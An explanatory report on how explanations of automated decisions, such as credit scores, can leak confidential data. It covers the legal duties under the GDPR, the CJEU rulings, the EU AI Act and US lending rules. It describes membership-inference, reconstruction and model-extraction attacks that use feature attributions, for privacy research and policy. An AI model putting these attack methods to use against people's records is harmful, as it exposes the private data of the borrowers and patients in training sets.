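# Explaining AI decisions without revealing the confidential data behind them

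## What an explanation contains and what may need to stay secret

Banks, employers and phone companies often use a statistical model to decide, or help decide, what happens to an applicant. The model has learned patterns from the records of earlier customers, and it turns a new applicant's details into a score. Explainable AI is the field of research that produces readable reasons for such scores. People who get bad scores need those reasons to object, and EU law gives many of them a right to an explanation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. But an explanation also releases data. The provider (the organisation that runs the model and must explain its decisions) computes the explanation from the model, the applicant's details and often other customers' records, and an outsider can sometimes work backwards from it to those inputs.

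In an invented example, a bank refuses Dana a €10,000 loan because its model puts her risk of default at 38%, above the bank's limit of 25%. The model learned from 40,000 past borrowers, each of whom either repaid or defaulted.

### What the bank could send her

The least the bank could send is the score. Dana would learn how far she was from the limit and nothing about why.

A feature attribution gives each input, such as income or age, a number for its effect on the decision. Two methods dominate, SHAP and LIME. SHAP starts from a reference customer, say a typical approved one with a risk of 12%, and divides the 26 points between 12% and 38% among Dana's inputs. Suppose the result is +13 for heavy card use, +9 for a short credit history, +6 for a missed payment and −2 for a steady income. The +13 comes about like this. If the software takes the reference customer and changes only the card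 use to Dana's value, the risk rises by 6 points. Changing only the credit history adds 2. Changing both adds 22, because in this model the combination is far worse than either alone. So card use is worth 6 points if it changes first and 20 if it changes after the credit history. SHAP averages over every possible order and arrives at 13, and the same sum gives the credit history 9. The general formula appears in Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations*:

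φᵢ = Σ [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ] / ( M · C(M−1, |S|) )

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs. f(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values, and C(M−1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size.

LIME produces similar-looking numbers in a different way. It creates many slightly altered versions of Dana's application, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original.

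A counterfactual explanation is a similar case that the bank would have decided differently. Dana's might read, "Had you used less than 45% of your card limit, we would have approved the loan." To find one, an algorithm usually searches for a version of the application that flips the decision while staying as close as possible to the original (Huang and Grote, 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*).

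The bank could also show Dana a few similar past cases, such as borrowers who resembled her and defaulted. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) points out that these may be real people from the training data or artificial examples. The privacy risk depends mostly on which they are. Or the bank could publish a simplified copy of the whole model, called a global surrogate, such as a one-page decision tree that reproduces most of the model's decisions. This explains the bank's policy better than it explains Dana's refusal.

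Letters can combine these. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter generated from SHAP values for a record in a German credit dataset. The letter compares the 48-month repayment period the applicant requested with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. That average is information about other customers, and disclosing it is harmless if it covers thousands of people but riskier if it covers only six.

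### Understanding the reasons, and knowing they are the real ones

To contest the refusal, Dana has to understand the reasons in the letter and know that they are the ones that produced the 38%. An explanation can easily give her the first without the second. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a loan applicant who reads that her credit history is insufficient and understands this, but has no way to check it. Stewart also coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers won 1 of 11 without access to evidence about the system and 101 of 109 with at least partial access. Stewart attributes the gap largely to which cases reach court, so the figures are weak evidence of how much access would help somebody like Dana, but they do suggest that challenges without it rarely succeed.

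The stated reasons could be wrong partly because the bank has no motive to get them right. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, treat a loan refusal as a contest in which the bank expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, and the explanation methods leave the bank plenty of room to choose a convenient one. With SHAP, for example, the bank can get different numbers by choosing a different reference customer. At worst, the bank could state false reasons to conceal the real one. US lenders must state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, partly to deter discrimination, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that an unfaithful notice would let a lender name something innocuous when a protected characteristic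 was the actual basis.

An honest bank can also mislead applicants. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. It ranks reasons by a version of SHAP. In their example, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default (a rescaled form of the risk), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally between the credit history and the card use, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either item in the notice. If the card record contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

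Researchers disagree on what makes an explanation faithful, meaning true to how the model behaves. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and measures whether the prediction stays the same, while another deletes those inputs and measures whether the prediction changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so anyone who promises to verify the "real" reasons has to choose a definition of faithfulness first.

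Now suppose that Dana's file is wrong. The bank has her credit history as 14 months because it missed an old account under her former name. With the right figure her risk would be 22% and she would have the loan. The counterfactual about card use is perfectly accurate, and it would send her off to pay down her card for a year. Changing oneself to satisfy the model is what researchers call recourse, and it takes the decision as correct. Contesting starts from the suspicion that the decision is a mistake. Huang and Grote judge counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, go further: counterfactuals and LIME can show that the model errs somewhere near Dana, which is weak ground for overturning her own refusal. They list the evidence that would do it:

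- a wrong value in her file that changes the outcome once the bank corrects it;
- equally good models that disagree about her;
- a relevant fact that the model never took into account and that would reverse the decision.

Dana could gather some of this herself. But finding out whether equally good models disagree about her requires building those models, most likely from the same 40,000 files, which the bank cannot hand over.

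### Four secrets

The training records are the files of the 40,000 past borrowers, and the explained record is Dana's own data. She knows what is in her record, but other people could see her letter. Her record may not be in the training data, in which case protecting the past borrowers does not protect her.

An explanation can also disclose information about third parties. The missed payment in Dana's file was on an account she shared with a former partner, so a letter that lists it discloses something about the partner. The same concern applies to people whose files the bank uses only as the comparison group for SHAP. The bank also regards its model, which it paid to build, as a trade secret. Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, as summarised by the law firm Pinsent Masons, treats third-party data and commercially sensitive model details as separate concerns. They need different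 handling because the bank may waive its own secrecy but not the former partner's.

Some of this gets out with no attacker involved. Dana might simply recognise a neighbour in one of her "similar past cases".

### The attacks and how researchers score them

Deliberate attempts fall into three families. Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal something sensitive. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data amounts to a diagnosis. Reconstruction, which many papers call "model inversion", means recovering the contents of a record or one sensitive field in it. The target may be a past borrower or Dana. Model extraction means building a copy of the secret model from its answers. This harms the bank first, but an outsider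 can also experiment on the copy in private before going after people's records.

For model extraction, researchers usually report fidelity, the share of cases on which the copy agrees with the original, and the number of queries needed to make the copy. For reconstruction, they report the error in the recovered values, which means little unless we know how well an outsider could have guessed those values without the explanation.

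Membership inference needs more care, because accuracy, the obvious measure, is misleading. Suppose an outsider has a list of 20,000 names, half of them past borrowers in the bank's training data. An attack correctly flags 500 of these members and wrongly flags 100 of the non-members. The true-positive rate, the share of members flagged, is 5%, and the false-positive rate, the share of non-members flagged, is 1%. The attack is right about 10,400 of the 20,000 names, an accuracy of 52%, which is only slightly better than guessing. But five out of six of the flagged people were in the data.

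*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point by comparing two attacks. Attack A lets an outsider identify a known 0.1% of users perfectly but only guess at random about the rest. Attack B lets the outsider be right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, since 0.1% plus half of 99.9% is 50.05%, but attack A does serious harm to one user in a thousand, while attack B is useless.

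High accuracy can mislead too. Carlini and colleagues tried a simple, well-known attack on an image classifier and got 60% accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. The attack was good at identifying non-members. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, which *ImpMIA* (2025) describes as the primary measure in recent work. The false-positive rate has to be low because non-members usually outnumber members. If the outsider's list had 100,000 non-members instead of 10,000, a 1% false-positive rate would produce 1,000 false accusations alongside the 500 correct ones.

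### What the explanation adds

Outsiders can mount all of these attacks with predictions alone. The useful question is how much worse an explanation makes things, and the fullest treatment of it is a September 2026 review by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They define the marginal leakage of an explanation as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

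where M is whatever measure of success suits the attack, A is the attacker, o the model's prediction, e the explanation, K what the attacker knows already and Q the number of queries allowed. Everything except e has to stay fixed. If an outsider who sees only scores can identify 3% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate, and the same outsider with attributions can identify 5%, the explanation is responsible for 2 points.

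Few studies isolate how much an explanation helps an attacker copy a model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Yan and colleagues did so by copying image classifiers with and without feature attributions. The attributions improved the copies by 1.25 percentage points on images of handwritten digits and by 9.25 points on a harder set of photographs. In other papers, the attacker gets both an explanation and a better method, so the two effects can't be separated.

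Oksuz and colleagues also sort attacks by how the outsider comes to have an explanation. In Dana's case the five paths would look like this:

- The service releases it. The outsider sends applications to the bank and reads the explanations that come back.
- The outsider derives it. The bank returns only a score or a yes or no, and the outsider trains a stand-in model on those answers and explains that. Switching off the bank's explanations does not close this path.
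- Somebody passes it on or steals it. Dana forwards her letter to a debt adviser, or a thief copies it from the bank's archive.
- The outsider has privileged access, as a contractor might who can see how strongly each past borrower's file influenced the model.
- The bank publishes a global artefact, such as the one-page decision tree. The bank cannot take it back, and limits on queries are irrelevant.

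Under this scheme, it matters who asks for the explanation, whose data it concerns and who misuses it. These may be the same person or different people.

The review covers 25 studies: 13 on extraction, nine on membership inference and four on reconstruction, with one study counted in two categories. The search ended on 2 August 2026 and was not an exhaustive search under a formal protocol. The review excludes attacks that use only predictions (except as baselines), attacks that only distort an explanation, and leaks from the messages that computers exchange while training a model together. It mentions linking a counterfactual back to a named person but leaves this out of the comparison.

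Two earlier reviews were broader. Allana and colleagues selected 57 articles from 1,943 studies published between January 2019 and December 2024, including work on defences, and Nguyen and colleagues gathered about 50 papers up to March 2024. The 25 studies mostly examine explanations of single decisions, using tables of personal data or images, with little on text, audio or language models. Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank the explanation methods by risk because the studies differ in what the attacker knows and what counts as success. That seems right, and it means a leak measured on one model is poor evidence about Dana's bank.

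Four protections are available. In differential privacy, the provider adds calibrated random noise so that no single record changes the output by much. A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank convince Dana that it computed her explanation correctly from a secret model without showing her the model. A secure enclave lets an auditor run checks on confidential data inside a sealed part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read. Finally, the bank can show everything to a trusted third party, such as a regulator or a court, which tells Dana only what she needs to know.

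## What the law requires to be explained and lets be withheld

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely determines the minimum Dana's bank must tell her. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A provider that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person reach a human, give her side and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

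Neither article specifies how much information is enough, or what happens when the logic is a trade secret. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed both questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of 27 February 2025 about a very small phone contract.

### Ten euros a month

A mobile operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the court papers call CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more.

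D&B lost in October 2019, when the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from D&B's explanation how it had arrived at her score. D&B had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

That ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, turned CK down on the ground that D&B had already done enough, although D&B had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK took this to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the information D&B had given her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. Yet the assessment that lost her the €10-a-month phone contract had rated her a bad risk. D&B had apparently not explained the result that the phone company used.

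D&B owed her an explanation, even though it was the phone company that refused her, because of the CJEU's ruling in *SCHUFA Holding* on 7 December 2023. The Vienna case was paused for over a year while the Court decided this earlier one, in which a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA described its method to her in outline but kept the weights secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the lender would have to explain a score without knowing how it was calculated, and the agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain it.

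### What CK would need to check her score

The Vienna court had to work out exactly what D&B should hand over, and appointed an expert to say. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that D&B had used for each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK on each factor;
- the intervals within which different people get the same value, for example a range of birth years.

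With these, CK could redo the arithmetic. The expert thought that, to check whether this was the calculation D&B had actually used, CK also needed a list of the scores D&B had produced with the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after.

As an invented example, suppose D&B tells CK that her score of 58 consists of 20 points for her age band, 23 for her address and 15 for the time she has lived there. The sum is correct, but any three numbers that add up to 58 would pass that check, and a firm could pick them after the complaint arrived. A made-up table of points would almost certainly fail if it also had to reproduce the scores of 3,000 other people from the surrounding year.

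To run that test, CK would need the other people's ages and addresses as well as their scores. The Vienna court raised this difficulty in its third question to the CJEU. It asked whether information counts as "meaningful" only if the person can determine that it is accurate. If so, and if checking requires data about third parties, could the firm give those data only to the authority or the court, which would do the checking, or should CK get them pseudonymised, with the names replaced by codes? Pseudonymisation would not help much here, because a date of birth and an address usually identify somebody without the name.

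D&B's claim of secrecy also had some basis, because the formula, the points and the intervals together are the scoring model. If a firm sent them to every applicant who asked, anyone could copy the model without an extraction attack. The expert's list would therefore give CK an explanation he or she could fully verify, but it would expose both the model and the third parties.

### What the firm has to tell her

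The CJEU did not adopt the list. It held that CK can require D&B to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. She must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision. D&B must give her an explanation even if the model is complex.

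Article 22 lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. The Court reasoned that they can't do either properly if they don't understand why the decision was made, so it spoke of "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced.

The word "actually" matters most for CK. If the real assessment differed from the one D&B described to her, D&B must explain the difference and how it obtained the real result. The judges did not discuss whether the methods that providers use in practice meet this requirement. LIME's weights, for example, may describe only a stand-in for the procedure actually applied. A bank could argue that the weights approximate the real model near Dana's case, and a court might well accept that, but the approximation can be poor and Dana would not know.

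The Court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, like the line about card use in Dana's letter. It has an advantage over an attribution, because an auditor with access to the model can test it by changing one value and running the model again. However, counterfactuals can also reveal training records and the model.

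But the suggestion fits badly with the Court's own reasoning about contesting decisions, because a true statement about Dana's card use would satisfy the suggestion and leave the error in her credit history uncorrected.

Dana can also check her own data under the general right of access in Article 15, which the CJEU pointed out does not depend on the "logic involved" provision. That right exists so that people can make sure their data are correct and lawfully processed. Dana can ask for her file, see the wrong figure and have the bank correct it under Article 16. The same goes for a score or profile that a firm has generated about her. So she should ask for the file as well as the explanation. The judgment gives her no clear claim to other kinds of evidence that would help her overturn the refusal, such as equally good models that disagree about her.

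The Vienna court asked whether CK had a right to verify the explanation. The CJEU addressed this as part of its answer about procedure and principles, without saying yes or no. The most natural reading is that the explanation must be true but need not contain enough for her to prove it. If so, she can complain that an explanation is false, but someone else would have to determine whether it is.

### What only the regulator or the court sees

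The Court's second holding concerned an Austrian statute that generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law precludes such a provision, because a member state cannot decide in advance whether access or secrecy prevails when the two must be weighed case by case.

A provider that believes the explanation would contain trade secrets or third parties' personal data must instead give the "allegedly protected information" to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges based this on *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), in which they had allowed a national court to demand personal data and pass all or part of it to the other side, provided this went no further than necessary for a fair and effective hearing. They also repeated two limits from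 the regulation and earlier cases. A provider cannot refuse the person all information in order to protect others, and where possible it should communicate in a way that does not infringe others' rights.

Suppose Dana demands the reasons for her refusal, the exact weight of card use in the model, and the files of the similar past borrowers mentioned in her letter. The bank gives her the reasons and claims that the rest is protected. A regulator might let her have a rough range for the weight, so she could see whether card use mattered more than her credit history. It would probably give her nothing from the files, or only a summary covering enough people that none could be singled out. Because her right concerns the use of her own data, the 40,000 training records would stay with the bank unless she could show that her explanation depended on them.

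The bank's trade secret and its past borrowers' files probably deserve different treatment, although the Court put them under one procedure. Disclosing the trade secret would cost the bank money, and the bank can defend it in the proceedings. The past borrowers are not there, and most will not know that anyone is discussing their files.

This is a sensible way out, and it leaves at least three things unsettled.

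One open question is when a provider must send withheld material to the authority. Read literally, the ruling requires this whenever the provider thinks part of an explanation is protected, even if the applicant has not complained. On a narrower reading, the duty arises only once there is a dispute. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, expects further questions about when and how this consultation should happen, and an extra burden on regulators. A regulator that received every withheld scoring formula in the country would be able to review few of them.

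Another open question is what CK may do about evidence she can't see. The Vienna court called this arrangement a "black box" and asked which rights she must have in it, but the CJEU addressed only the balancing of the competing interests. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, EU law lets judges restrict who reads the documents, as long as at least one person from each side and their lawyers can read them. That rule doesn't directly cover access requests, but it would be natural for CK's lawyer to ask for the same arrangement.

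The third point matters most for explanations generally. Under the ruling, the authority receives the material to decide what the person may see. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority should independently verify the accuracy of the firm's information, but the ruling does not require anyone to recompute a score. Regulators can do so, since the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need and binds their staff to professional secrecy, but they may not have the people or the time.

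After the judgment, CK's case went back to the administrative court in Vienna, which still had to decide exactly what D&B must do. By then, more than five years had passed since the original ruling in her favour.

### The rules that are changing

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves out many people who were refused by a human who had seen a score. SCHUFA narrows this gap when the decision depends mostly on the score, and *Article 86* of the EU AI Act would narrow it further. Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that somebody took "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes systems for credit scoring and hiring. A person who considers that such a decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played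 and of the main elements of the decision.

The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, rather than on the company that develops it, the provider. In a case like CK's, the deployer would be the phone company, which might know very little about how D&B's model works. The article applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right, so it would mostly help people who lack that right under the GDPR.

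Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. But according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Act's general starting date did not move, and the amendment postpones only certain duties and types of system.

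It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is one of the Act's remedies, not one of the requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that it has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems as the Act defines them, and the rules for those systems do not apply until December 2027. A bank's lawyers would surely argue for the later date, and they may be right. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the amendment also sets a new date for people's right under Article 26(11) to be told when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. This is a practical obstacle to using Article 86, because few people ask for an explanation of a system they have not heard of.

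The GDPR itself may also change, since the European Commission proposed a separate package of amendments in November 2025. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal for Article 22 as a move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to such decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. A decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present Dana could argue that her bank did not need an automated system to refuse her, because loan officers have long made such decisions. That argument would fail under the Commission's wording, though she would keep the right to contest the refusal.

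The member states have resisted part of this. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later compromise draft dated 21 May, restores the article's wording as a right. Its preamble still states that the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent it from being automated.

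Two other amendments could matter as much to somebody in CK's position. The Commission wanted to let providers refuse access requests made "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A bank might use this against an applicant who wants her file to contest a loan refusal. The May draft instead requires the provider to show that the person making the request has an abusive intention. But its examples of abuse include requests meant to harm a judicial procedure, which a provider involved in a lawsuit could interpret too broadly.

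The Commission's other proposed amendment would change the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for somebody who has no reasonable means of identifying the person behind it. A firm could then argue that a coded list of other people's scores is not personal data in CK's hands, which would make the expert's check much easier to allow. The change would also weaken the protection of the people on the list. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states have kept the existing definition.

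EU member states agreed on a common position on amending the GDPR on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Until they finish, Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR apply in the form the CJEU interpreted.

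### Reasons without numbers in the United States

For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, but the duty is narrow. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and that the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply list "length of residence" as a reason.

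Dana's American letter might list heavy use of card limits, a short credit history and a missed payment, but it would give no weights or threshold. The commentary suggests ways for lenders to pick the reasons, such as comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Those averages describe other customers, and they stay inside the bank. An outsider could learn much less from the letter than from a table of SHAP values.

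The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered, but the applicant, like CK in Vienna, cannot check this from the notice. Because the notice doesn't disclose the formula, regulators usually have no conflict with trade secrecy to resolve. The applicant can more easily check her data for errors. If the lender used a credit bureau report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute its contents. She could notice, for example, that an account under her former name is missing.

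When a public body makes the decision, the constitution adds a further protection, because the government may not take away a protected interest, such as a secure job, without due process. Teachers in Houston challenged their school district on this ground. The district decided whom to dismiss using ratings based partly on SAS software that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. SAS treated the method as a trade secret and would not disclose it even to the district.

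In May 2017 a federal judge refused to throw out the teachers' due process claim. A teacher had no meaningful way to check that the software had calculated her score correctly, and the district accepted that mistakes could happen. The teachers' expert, who saw far more of the code than any teacher would, could not reproduce the scores. The judge also faced the problem that each score depended on other teachers' results, so correcting one could change the rest, and a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone's. The Vienna court later put the same problem to the CJEU.

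The judge's remedy differed from the CJEU's. SAS could keep its secret, but if that was incompatible with due process, the district would have to stop basing dismissals on the scores. The case settled that October, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify. This remedy helps only people facing a public body. Dana's bank is a private company, and in the US it could go on using a model that nobody outside can check, as long as it sent her the list of reasons.

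## How feature attributions reveal who was in the training data

A US bank's refusal notice lists reasons but not how much each one counted. A feature attribution includes those weights, and an outsider can sometimes use them to work out whether a particular person's file was in the model's training data.

### Why the numbers differ for past borrowers

During training, a flexible model can fit the quirks of individual records along with the general pattern, which researchers call overfitting. Its scores for borrowers in the training data are then close to 0% or 100%, far from the boundary where the decision would flip, and a small change in one input barely moves them. Scores for new people more often fall in between, where the same change moves them a lot. An attribution measures how much each input moves the score, so attributions tend to be smaller and less spread out for people in the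 training data than for everyone else.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the slope of the score f as input xᵢ changes:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Many models first compute a raw total z and then squeeze it into a probability, f = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In that case

φᵢ = f(1 − f) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

Suppose Petra once borrowed from Dana's bank and repaid, and the bank's overfitted model puts her risk at 1%. Omar has almost the same finances but has never been a customer, and the model puts his risk at 20%. The factor f(1 − f) is 0.0099 for Petra and 0.16 for Omar. If the inputs affect the raw total equally for both, every number in Omar's attribution is about 16 times as large as Petra's. An outsider with both people's details could submit an application for each, compare the explanations and guess that Petra was in the data.

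The outsider also needs a cut-off between "small" and "large" attributions. The usual way to find one is to train stand-ins for the real model, called shadow models, on similar data. The outsider knows who was in the shadow models' training data, and so can see which cut-off best separates members from non-members. Even the best cut-off can misclassify people, because a newcomer with excellent finances may also get a risk of 1% and a tiny attribution. The attack works only to the extent that the model's predictions are more confident for its training records than for comparable new ones.

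SHAP and LIME do not measure the slope at a single point. SHAP's number for an input is the weighted average, given earlier, of f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) over all groups S of other inputs. LIME picks the weights wᵢ of a simple formula g(z) = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ so as to minimise

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here z ranges over altered copies of the record (it no longer means the raw total), π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. Both methods depend on the model's scores for altered copies. Many of these copies describe no real person, such as a 19-year-old with a thirty-year credit history. For some years, this seemed to suggest that the methods did not reveal who was in the training data.

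### The first measurements

Shokri, Strobel and Zick ran the first extensive tests in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), training neural networks on six datasets. Two contained small photographs. Two were wide tables with 100 possible answers each, one of shopping histories with 600 yes/no columns and one of Texas hospital stays with 6,170. The last two were narrower tables with two possible answers, one of census records and the other, with 127 columns, of diabetic patients. Half of the records in every test were members, meaning they had been in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker called a record a member if the variance of its attribution, meaning the spread of the numbers across inputs, was below a cut-off.

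The attack using gradients beat guessing on the shopping and hospital-stay tables. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of up to 60%. The attack failed on the photographs because the variance differs widely between pictures, whether or not they were in the training data. Every attack failed on the census and diabetes tables, including one that used the model's error on the true answer and no explanation.

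Gradient methods leaked most because they directly measure how close a record is to the model's decision boundary. Related methods leaked about as much or somewhat less, including integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a straight path from a reference record to the real one. The attack failed on LIME and on SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the record. Shokri and colleagues suspected that this was because both methods use altered copies, and training doesn't determine how a model should score records unlike those it learned from. They argued that if a model has memorised a record, a good explanation should reflect that, so an explanation that reveals nothing about membership may be a poor one. Allana and colleagues repeat the point in their review.

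The evidence for LIME's safety was also weak. LIME took several seconds per record, so Shokri and colleagues tested it on models with only 1,000 training records. On those models, the gradient attack failed on the shopping dataset too. The Texas dataset was the only one where gradients revealed membership and LIME did not.

Overfitting explains much of the difference in how well the attack works across datasets. The Texas model was right on 98% of its training records and 52% of new ones, and the shopping model on 100% and 75%. The census model scored 85% on both, and the diabetes model 64% and 61%. When Shokri and colleagues trained a model for longer, the attack improved.

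The number of columns matters as well. In experiments on artificial datasets of 20,000 records with between one and 10,000 columns, the size of the gradient had almost no relation to membership up to about 100 columns. The relation was clear with thousands of columns, but weakened again at the top of the range, where the models stopped learning properly. This is probably because 20,000 records fill the space densely when there are few columns, so any new record has near neighbours in the training data and the model's decision boundary has little room to bend around one person. With thousands of columns, almost every record is far from the others, which leaves the boundary room to bend around it.

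An attacker who already knew the model's error on the true answer gained no measurable advantage from also seeing the explanation. This is less reassuring for a service that returns only "refused" and a list of attributions, because the explanation may then be the attacker's best source of information about who was in the training data.

### Using the attribution as a map

*Please Tell Me More*, a 2024 paper by Liu, Wu and colleagues, introduced an attack that used attributions differently. The paper first repeated the older approach on four image datasets at a stricter 0.1% false-positive rate. An attack that used only the model's output found between 0.1% and 0.5% of members. With attributions from seven methods added, including SHAP and LIME, it found between 0.1% and 0.6%, and on one dataset the attributions made the attack worse.

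A later attack uses the attribution to rank pixels by importance instead of searching its values for a signal. The attacker degrades the picture step by step, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important, and records how fast the model's confidence falls. Removing the important pixels generally lowers confidence more on a training picture than on a new one, and an attack model learns to tell the two apart from their confidence curves.

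On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, the attack reached an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 across the seven explanation methods. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 2.2% to 3.7% of members, at least 22 times as many as guessing would.

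The explanation contributes less to this result than the headline suggests. Oksuz and colleagues point to the paper's own ablation (a test that removes one component at a time), in which the attacker divides the picture into segments and degrades them without using any explanation. That version also beats the older attacks by a wide margin, so much of the gain comes from querying the model on many altered versions of the same picture.

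*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a stronger variant of the attack, which also uses the history of the model's errors during training. On CIFAR-100, this variant identified between 15.7% and 16.5% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, depending on which of seven explanation methods the attacker used. This narrow range gives little support, at least for this variant, to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that better explanations may leak more.

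An attacker who can query a model freely may not need the provider's explanation, because they can estimate which inputs matter and build the attribution map themselves. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack of this type by Ma and colleagues, in which the model returns only its final answer and the attacker can make at most 500 queries. The attack reaches high precision by concentrating on records that look especially vulnerable, so it draws no conclusions about most people.

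Liu and colleagues also tested two existing defences, one applied to the model and one to its output, and neither was effective. The output defence was MemGuard, which adds a little carefully chosen noise to the model's confidence scores to mislead an attack model. Its failure is not very surprising, since its designers built it to disguise a single set of scores, while this attack uses the pattern across many.

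### Calibrating the test to each person

The variance attack of Shokri and colleagues is crude because it applies one cut-off to every record, even though some records produce small attributions in any model, whether or not they were in its training data. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, therefore asked what attribution is normal for each record.

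Their attacker trains many shadow models, some with the target record in the training data and some without, and computes the record's attribution in each. This gives two bell curves for the variance v of the attribution, one for each case. The attacker then looks at the value from the real model and computes

Λ = p(v | "in" curve) / p(v | "out" curve)

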